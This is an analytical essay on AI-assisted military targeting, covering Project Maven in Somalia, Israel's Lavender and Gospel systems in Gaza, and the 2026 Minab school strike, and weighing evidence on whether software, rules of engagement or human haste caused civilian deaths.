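Suchman's title refers to *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on the guidance of American nuclear missiles. The Air Force could not test the missiles on their wartime route over the Arctic to the Soviet Union, so it fired test missiles from California to a lagoon in the Pacific, and engineers used these flights to estimate how accurate the missiles would be in a war. Critics, some of whom preferred bombers, doubted that the results would apply to an untested route. MacKenzie showed that a figure for the missiles' accuracy depended on people agreeing that the tests were enough like a war, though he did not conclude that the missiles would miss.

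MacKenzie's missile engineers were concerned with whether a warhead would land on a base that somebody else had chosen. Critics of drones mostly accept that the missile will hit what the crew aims at. Suchman says accuracy is "reinvented" when these hits are used as evidence about who was standing there. MacKenzie's method also suits Maven, because a set of labelled images substitutes for the battlefield, as the lagoon used in missile tests did for the Soviet Union, and people can reasonably disagree about how good a substitute it is.

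Her main evidence on identification is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the records list 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians, another 190 as children, and the remaining 2,565 (77%) only as "other". This undermines Brennan's confidence, since outsiders do not know who most of the dead were. But it does not show that most of them were the wrong people, and all of these strikes took place before Maven.

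Her distinction between aiming and choosing also fits Maven less neatly than it fits a missile, because Maven's software does not guide anything. It is meant to improve identification, or at least the part of it that a camera can show. She therefore needs a further argument against Maven, and she adds that American forces choose targets by "stereotypic categorisation", through racial profiling and assumptions about suspicious behaviour, and that automating the process will build these judgements into it.

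*Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman 2022) extends this argument to situational awareness as a whole. Robert Work had said that AI could help ensure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". Suchman objects that this assumes the situation exists independently of the armed forces and that enough data would reveal it. In her view, American forces help to create the enemies they look for and dismiss as noise whatever does not fit their categories. Her argument is persuasive about a label like "militant", since officials decide who counts as one, but less so about physical facts such as whether a truck is on the road.

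### FlatWorld

Suchman had earlier studied FlatWorld, a military training simulator with a built-in enemy. In 1999 the Army gave the University of Southern California $45 million over five years for an institute that would apply Hollywood's methods to military training. The institute ran FlatWorld from 2001 to 2007 in a warehouse near Los Angeles. Its designers surrounded a room with large screens, like the painted flats of a stage set. A trainee could open a real door onto a virtual town square while speakers in the floor imitated the shaking of an explosion. The Marines later used the idea for a mock Iraqi village in a disused tomato factory.

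Suchman's article *Configuring the Other* (2016) relies on more than a thousand files that Jarrell Pair, FlatWorld's lead designer, gave her. One is a video tour from 2005. Viewers hear calls to prayer and distant gunfire before Pair opens the door. Inside, he uses a tablet to make a "bad guy" appear, gets rid of him by pressing a button and puts a "good guy" in his place. In a 2013 talk, published as *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), Suchman describes the bad guy as a stereotypical terrorist with a scarf and an automatic weapon, and the good guy as a clean-cut American infantryman. A small boy also calls out to the visitors and throws virtual rocks at them.

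Suchman argues that such a simulator helps to produce the enemy it is supposed to teach soldiers to recognise. The designers decide who is dangerous before the trainee opens the door, just as a labeller chooses a category before the model gets the image. In both cases, a high score shows agreement with the designers or labellers.

But she has little evidence about what soldiers learned, because she analysed files and a demonstration and did not watch anyone train or follow them to Iraq. *Micro-Ethnographies of the Screen*, an account of a visit to FlatWorld, describes an alley where the recruit had to decide whether to shoot a figure who was sometimes a "swarthy enemy combatant" and sometimes a fellow soldier or a civilian. So the designers meant people to practise holding their fire too, even if they made the enemy recognisable by his complexion.

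### What better detection can fix

Work, who had launched Maven, gave the best reply to this kind of criticism in February 2021, while co-chairing a national commission on AI. He cited a Center for Naval Analyses study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. About half of the cases in which forces hit a non-combatant or a prohibited target came from misidentification, and a human had made each of those mistakes. Work hypothesised that AI would make fewer of them. He admitted that nobody had proved this, but thought there was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

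Humans made all the mistakes, but this means little because they also made all the correct identifications. A proper comparison would give people and software the same scenes, including some where the right answer was not to attack. Better identification also would not remove the causes of the other half of the wrongful hits. But Work's argument requires only that some of the misidentifications involve things a camera can show, and some plainly do.

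In April 2018 an American strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. The task force had mistaken them for one adult man, and according to the Pulitzer Center (2023) it never knew how many people it had killed. A good detector might have counted two people and recognised that one was small, without anyone having to define a militant. Suchman's claim that automating the analysis "can only" make such operations worse is therefore too strong. The outcome would still depend on whether anyone had set the software to look for children and whether the people deciding on the strike paid attention to what it found. At Uruzgan, the screeners had reported children and the strike went ahead.

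Better detection can also lead to strikes on the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the experience of Barakat, a Syrian labourer who was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends in October 2019. About 300 metres away, American commandos were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm, and both his friends died.

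If Barakat's account is right, the software outperformed the human observers, and the three men would otherwise have got home. Someone still had to decide that the vehicle was a threat, and nothing published so far suggests that Maven made that decision. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

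### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that American special forces used in their campaign against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi reports that the first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, whereas Suchman, citing the magazine Defense One, says the training footage came from the Middle East.

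Shabibi used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. He published the results with Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its Somali records from official statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal military documents that journalists had obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's figures, and the last row below is derived from them.

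| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over thirty of 153, but a difference of that size could arise by chance.

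Maven may have helped increase the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. If it did, total deaths could have risen even though each identification became more reliable. But the government had also changed the rules in March 2017, when President Trump approved the designation of parts of southern Somalia as an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

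The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules, without mentioning Maven. The effect of the rules is not entirely clear either. According to Truthout, General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians even though he no longer had to clear strikes with the White House.

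The two explanations are even harder to separate because the new rules came about nine months before Maven, so Shabibi's "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. A better test would compare strikes under the same rules with and without the software, but outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

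*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in The Intercept, also claims that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi's figures do not support Work's hypothesis. But the secrecy that prevents anyone from attributing the deaths to Maven would also hide any evidence that it had prevented some. The Pentagon is much better placed to look for such evidence, since it can find out which strikes used the software.

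### Who counts the dead

A spokesperson for Palantir, now Maven's main contractor, told Shabibi that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi's article contains no response from the Pentagon, so readers have to look to earlier disputes for the military's view of the casualty figures. The Star's *Civilians pay with their lives in US secret war in Somalia* (2019) reports that Amnesty International investigated five strikes from 2017 and 2018 and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. US Africa Command insisted at the time that it had killed no civilians.

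In 2017 General Stephen Townsend, who later took over that command, wrote about the war in Iraq and Syria that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current. Amnesty found that American forces in Somalia were not investigating strikes on the ground. Amnesty's own researchers had to rely on interviews in Mogadishu and telephone calls, because al-Shabaab bans smartphones in the areas it controls and treats anyone who talks to foreigners as a spy.

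The monitors' counts also vary. For 2018, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes that killed between two and eight civilians. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a summary of the campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of only 91 deaths in almost nineteen years, while American forces have confirmed five. The summary leaves out reports that Airwars considers weak. Including them raises the minimum to 244, so Shabibi probably counted some of them.

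A broader count is defensible where witnesses are so hard to reach, but it makes the comparison sensitive to how closely observers were watching in each period. Amnesty sent researchers to Mogadishu in October 2018, during Shabibi's "after" period. If journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to Somalia once the strikes increased, they would have recorded a larger share of the deaths, and better reporting would explain some of the apparent rise.

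## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza, from 2023

A drone's camera can show a pickup truck but not whom the driver works for, which limited what Maven's software could identify. Israeli intelligence had more information in Gaza, where it could tap the phone networks and had collected data on most of the 2.3 million residents. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. In the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israeli officers used software to search the intelligence data for people and buildings to attack.

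How much the software decided is in dispute. Much of the public debate goes back to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the systems. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) published its own account that June and was still updating it in October 2026.

### Buildings, people and homes

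The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the IDF, it combines data from separate sources to suggest places that may be linked to an armed group, and an analyst then examines the basis for each suggestion. The IDF first used it in operations in 2021. Aviv Kohavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, boasted that the new AI tools could supply at least a hundred targets a day, twice as many as intelligence units used to find in a year. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend reports this in a 2024 essay for the London Review of Books.

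Abraham's sources told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. They said engineers had given the program data on known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, and it had learned which characteristics they shared. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind. The book lists clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and often changing address, though people fleeing bombs may well do the last two.

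Officers set the rating at which a person became a target, and they changed it over time. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. The list peaked at about 37,000 names. B. also said that when the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, the machine began to select police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the data team, was troubled that the training examples included civil defence workers. If so, Lavender had been trained to identify people with civilian jobs, and a test against the same labels would have counted those people as correct identifications.

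The third program, Where's Daddy, tracked thousands of listed people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### Twenty seconds

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army let officers adopt Lavender's entire list. Analysts had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the only check on someone listed as a junior militant was whether the person was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a female voice on the phone meant the program had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and felt that he had "zero added value as a human".

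The IDF describes a very different process.

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating for almost everyone in Gaza, and from it a list of targets | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| Check on identity | Seconds, to confirm that a junior suspect was male | An analyst's independent examination, then approval by an intelligence officer |
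| Risk to civilians | A fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Final decision | Often a "rubber stamp" | An operational commander, after legal and other advice |

Both accounts may be partly right. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), Patrick Kingsley and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They describe Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which seems closer to the IDF's account than to Abraham's. But three officers told them that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant. Other officers waited until they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied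 on Lavender alone.

One of the IDF's denials is hard to reconcile with what its own officers have said. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the IDF denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. But in a 2023 lecture, footage of which Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though, like the IDF, he insisted that people made the decisions.

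A Washington Post investigation found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how intelligence had been derived. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had faced the same problem.

### Ten per cent of 37,000

If one name in ten on Lavender's list of 37,000 was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. If that error rate was estimated from a sample of 300 names, for example, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents who did not belong to Hamas, which is impressive by one measure, but Gaza's population is so large that this still comes to thousands of people.

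The true number could well be higher. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the 90% figure may not have held on days when B. and his colleagues ran short of targets. The analysts had also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed its police, rather than specifically for membership of its military wing. Checking for a male voice would have removed women from the list, but B. said that most of the mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

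The 3,700 people were marked but not necessarily attacked or killed, and Abraham gives no figure for how many people on the list the air force bombed.

### Goodfriend's interviews

Goodfriend was studying Israeli surveillance before the war. In *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023), she drew on interviews with Palestinian residents, a senior Israeli general and others to examine Blue Wolf, a biometric identification system that soldiers use in the West Bank city of Hebron. Her dissertation, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), is based on three years of ethnographic research with Israeli intelligence veterans, Palestinian advocates and influencers, and civilians on both sides. For the London Review of Books, she interviewed veterans, some of whom had served in autumn 2023 and others who had left the military a decade earlier. She changed their names and met them in places like cafés and parks,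 so she heard their recollections of the work but did not observe it.

Her interviews suggest that analysts were used to such software long before anyone approved Lavender's list. David, who finished his compulsory service in 2020, saw speech-to-text programs and searchable databases replace wiretaps. Alon, an analyst in the late 2010s, used tools that ranked West Bank civilians, many of them minors, by how likely they were to carry out an attack. He remembered a "romance with big data", in which people earned rewards for projects with "artificial intelligence" in the title.

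The programs were also easy to use. In *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024), Goodfriend quotes a reservist called Isaac, who likened the targeting systems to any other search engine and compared using them to "looking up a friend on social media". Another veteran, Ben, recalled civilian contractors in jeans building such interfaces on his base in 2014.

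There was a demand for targets after 7 October. David volunteered for a unit that monitored people in Gaza but did not choose targets. The army turned it into a targeting unit, and the people it had been watching, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations, became possible targets. The data got worse at the same time, because mobile networks were down and Hamas's fighters had thrown away their phones. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," David told her. Alon described the army's attitude as "OK, we let the machines do it", but added that commanders wanted to bomb as much as they could.

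In a later conference paper, *Israel, AI, and the Military*, Goodfriend argues that soldiers who see the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts lose some of their capacity for moral reasoning. Interviews can show that the work felt remote, but they can't show that these soldiers reasoned worse than earlier ones who listened to the calls themselves. B., who held nearly the opposite view, trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and everyone in his unit had lost someone. Goodfriend's sources may also be unusually critical, since one of them, David, had signed an open letter refusing to keep serving in the war.

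### Too much trust, or too much permission

Many critics attribute the civilian deaths to the effects of speed and automation on judgement. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that a machine's apparent authority can displace human scrutiny of its output, producing more targets but not necessarily more accurate ones. They write mainly about American targeting in Iran and mention Lavender only in passing. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the author warns that the scale and speed of target production may erode restraint, but describes this argument as theoretical and not based on empirical findings.

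Lindsay, who had watched Navy SEALs assemble target files in Iraq, thinks lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. He makes this claim in one sentence of his March 2026 article for Georgia Tech and offers no evidence there. David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, similarly said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules.

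Kingsley and his colleagues supply much of the evidence Lindsay leaves out. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and they were rarely allowed to risk as many as ten civilian deaths.

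The Israeli military attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. In 2014 it telephoned his neighbours twice and dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning and dropped a one-ton bomb, which killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour. The military knew who he was both times, so misplaced trust in a program's identification can't explain the difference. The strike also came before officers could, by Abraham's account, adopt Lavender's list wholesale.

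One of the officers Abraham interviewed gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombed a thousand such homes, killing everyone inside, and one in ten of the marked men was not a militant. The strikes would kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the hundred mistaken strikes and save 1,100 people. The other 9,000 civilians would still die, because the rules allowed officers to bomb a militant at home with his family.

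The death toll also depended on how many homes the army could find. If analysts working by hand had found only a hundred homes in the time the software took to find a thousand, the same rules would have killed about a tenth as many people. The rules also created the need for the software, since the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before it decided to attack them all. Part of the toll therefore comes from the rules and the software together and can't be attributed to either alone.

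Officers also relied on a crude calculation to apply the limit on civilian deaths. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone activity to estimate what share of residents remained in each, and usually assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, so the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful. But 52 people were sheltering inside, and at least 42 died, twice as many as the limit allowed. An officer who trusted the estimate could have believed the strike was within the limit.

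The 20-second check that critics often cite is also ambiguous evidence of automation bias. Abraham's sources said the army had told them to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order, with no need to look at the underlying intelligence. If so, officers who didn't look at it were following the army's rules, and any bias would lie with the commanders who decided that a 90% score on one sample was good enough.

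People do not always defer to software, either. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an abstract describing experiments in which trust in military AI varied with the person, the stakes and the interface. Explanations of the AI's reasoning made people less averse to its recommendations but also more thoughtful about them.

### What would settle it

Comparing units would be the best way to test whether uncritical reliance on the software or the rules on civilian deaths mattered more. The order of 7 October set the same limit on civilian deaths for strikes on low-ranking militants, but some units accepted a listing in Lavender while others insisted on hearing the man incriminate himself. If the stricter units rejected many names and killed far fewer civilians per strike, uncritical reliance on the software mattered a great deal. If their strikes were about as deadly, the rules probably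 mattered more. Researchers would have to compare similar targets, because units hunting senior commanders had more time and were allowed to kill more civilians per strike.

Changes over time could also help separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. On 5 November 2023 the leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. If deaths per strike fell sharply after that while the software stayed the same, it would suggest that the rules were responsible. But by then people had fled much of northern Gaza and the air force was running low on guidance kits for its bombs, and either could have changed the number of deaths.

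The IDF could measure automation bias directly by inserting names it knew to be wrong into the list and recording how many the analysts caught, first in 20 seconds and then with an hour and access to the raw intelligence. Its records of how often analysts rejected a name would also help, but its published account doesn't give that figure. The IDF may also have no count of the civilians its strikes killed. Eleven officers told Kingsley's team that the military rarely tried to make one, even when it reviewed a strike.

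For now, the evidence about the rules is firmer than the evidence about Lavender. The New York Times reporters also relied mostly on anonymous soldiers, but they reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew them, and the IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed. The figures for Lavender come from a handful of people. Four of Abraham's sources gave the total of 37,000, and the detailed account of the 20-second check comes from one source, B.

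Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved wholesale use of the list. Another remembered that the list grew a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, Lavender had little to do with the deadliest weeks of the bombing.

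## The Maven Smart System and the school strike in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after taking over the drone-video project that Google had abandoned. Reporters and members of Congress soon asked whether an AI had chosen the school. The building had been in an American database as a military site for years, whereas the disputed software in Gaza had picked out people whom nobody had listed before.

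### From a point on the map to a strike

In *Kill Chain*, an essay for Artificial Bureaucracy, Kevin Baker describes what a Maven operator sees. He based the description on product demonstrations, conference talks and training material. Operators used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to build the case for a target. Maven puts all of these systems on one screen. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says Maven has more than 179 data feeds.

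One view is a map with layers of data. The software marks possible targets and assigns each a confidence level. With three clicks, an operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection and sends it into the queue. Another view resembles a project management board, with a column for each stage of the targeting process. Targets move from left to right as people make decisions about them. The software then ranks the available combinations of weapon and aircraft or launcher, and an officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, the choice goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution.

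Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has called Maven an "abstraction layer", a programmer's term for something that hides the complexity underneath it. Hiding that complexity saves much clerical work, but it also means that an operator may no longer need to know which database a label came from or when anyone last checked it.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven in 2020 in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The exercise started in a basement at Fort Bragg and grew to include live fire across several states. The organisers compared their results with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the whole theatre. In the exercise, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of work. By 2024 the goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Baker takes these figures from a Georgetown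 University study and the Army Times.

A thousand decisions an hour leaves 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divide the work and each decides alone, a person has 72 seconds per target. If every target needs a second opinion, that falls to 36 seconds.

This was a goal for an exercise, and American forces did not reach it in the war in Iran. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and planners had prepared targets in advance. Even 20 people working around the clock could have spent nearly half an hour on each target. Even so, Just Security puts the pace at ten times what staff could process before Maven.

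Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and the account doesn't include how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, he had good reason to keep accepting them.

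### The building in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, from 2016 a wall separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

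The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as a military facility. Baker writes that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It reports that in 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

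The New York Times also found that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may have failed to recognize the school because the file described a base.

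Officials apparently knew that the database was neglected. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that the agency was supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went unreviewed for longer. Analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. The former analyst and his colleagues routinely warned their superiors, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

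Before the war, Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and Amnesty International USA gives 156, including 120 children. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* gives Iran's total as at least 168. ARY News reports that 168 pupils and 14 teachers died, perhaps because someone mistook the total for the number of pupils. Baker's subtitle refers to 175 children, but his text gives 175 to 180 people of all ages.

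### What the investigation has established

By early March, a preliminary military review had found that American forces were probably responsible. The full investigation began that month. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg anonymously that by September it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

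The officials blamed an accumulation of small failures. The order for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, work on the target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the software and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

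Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. The officials couldn't tell whether a review would have raised doubts about the building. A reviewer might well have found the school by mapping the area's civilian buildings from current sources, but would not have found it by using the same database.

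Just Security mentions later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. That would be a different mistake from trusting Maven to give a warning, but both could have happened if different people made them. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders can't tell what the warnings were or who saw them.

Congress has added little about the strike itself. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so they were not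 there to report the Pentagon's findings. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough to tell whether a person always approves strikes and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

The evidence about the software's part in the strike is therefore uneven.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
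|---|---|
| The school went into Maven labelled as a military site | Officials involved in the investigation |
| It came out among the recommended first-day targets | The same officials, who have not explained how far software determined the order |
| Staff trusted Maven to catch old or inconsistent records | The same officials, speaking of "some" personnel |
| Nobody checked the building properly because there was no time | An inference from the pace; no figure is public for the time anyone spent on this target |
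| A language model chose the school | No public evidence |

### Baker's argument about procedure

Baker thinks the public argument about chatbots distracted people from the cause of the strike. No set of rules covers every case, so an organisation depends on people who notice when a category no longer fits. It can't openly admit this, because its authority comes from appearing to follow rules, so the written procedure leaves out these people's judgment. Anyone trying to speed up the work can then mistake that judgment for waste.

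Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, writes scornfully of weekly reports, presentations to senior leaders and meetings to prepare for other meetings. Baker sees these as the occasions when someone might have said that a file looked odd. He argues that Maven kept the formal steps, as columns on a board, but removed the time and discretion that had made them work. The file on the school looked like every other file in the queue. Nobody did a web search, which would have shown that the building was a school.

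This builds on Suchman's point that every instruction relies on unstated work, and it explains how every stage could approve the target without anyone breaking a rule. It also returns responsibility to the people who decided to hurry. Baker thinks the phrase "AI error" excuses them.

But the label was wrong for about ten years, and for much of that time the Army had not begun testing Maven. The slower procedure had not corrected it. The analyst in 2019 used the discretion that Baker values, but it made no difference because the note was in the wrong system. Maven is meant to merge separate systems, so a connection to that one might have done more for the children in Minab than another meeting. More time helps only if somebody uses it to check where the label came from, and the CIA's reviewers approved the wrong building before the Belgrade bombing even though they were in no hurry.

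Baker's historical examples have the same difficulty. In the Vietnam War, the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a supply route through the jungle, and computers in Thailand predicted where the convoys would be. The North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines to fool the sensors. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but the CIA reported that the trucks claimed in one year outnumbered all those believed to exist in North Vietnam. The programme ran for years, so haste can't have been the main problem. The Air Force was judging the system by the system's own output, and similarly, no one seems to have checked the Minab database entry against anything outside the database.

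In 2003 Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed the intended person. Baker blames the speed of the process. However, 2,000 people worked on targeting in that war, so a large staff did not prevent the mistakes.

### The British-led shifts

Baker's best evidence that slowness can save lives also comes from the invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied how the coalition's air operations centre handled targets that turned up at short notice. Royal Air Force officers led some of the shifts, and they went back over the risks and benefits before approving an attack, whereas American leaders pressed ahead. Fyfe credited the British officers with a "very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant harm to civilians or their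 property.

The comparison is unusually useful because both groups worked in the same centre during the same war. But the British also followed stricter rules of engagement. They may have avoided accidents because they took longer, because their rules excluded the riskiest strikes, or because they approved fewer strikes. Baker doesn't give the number of strikes for either group. If one strike in a hundred normally caused a serious accident and the British-led shifts approved a hundred, they would have had a 37% chance of avoiding serious accidents by luck alone. Baker also doesn't mention how many targets escaped while the officers deliberated, which a commander would want to know before copying them.

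Fyfe's account does support the narrower claim that the British officers had the authority to slow things down and used it many times. In the Minab case, by contrast, most of the people assigned to raise concerns about civilians had lost their jobs, and the one who remained at Central Command had no part in reviewing the site.

### What language models did

Baker argues that language models such as Anthropic's Claude had little to do with choosing targets. Computer vision detects objects in satellite images, and other software combines radar, drone video and intelligence. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and to write and answer queries. He says they do not detect targets or match weapons to them. A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that it helps staff get through intelligence reports faster, and that people decide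 what to strike.

Other writers give language models a larger role. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, agree that the models arrived late but write that the United States used them in Iran to identify and prioritise targets. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that American forces engaged in 96 hours. Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

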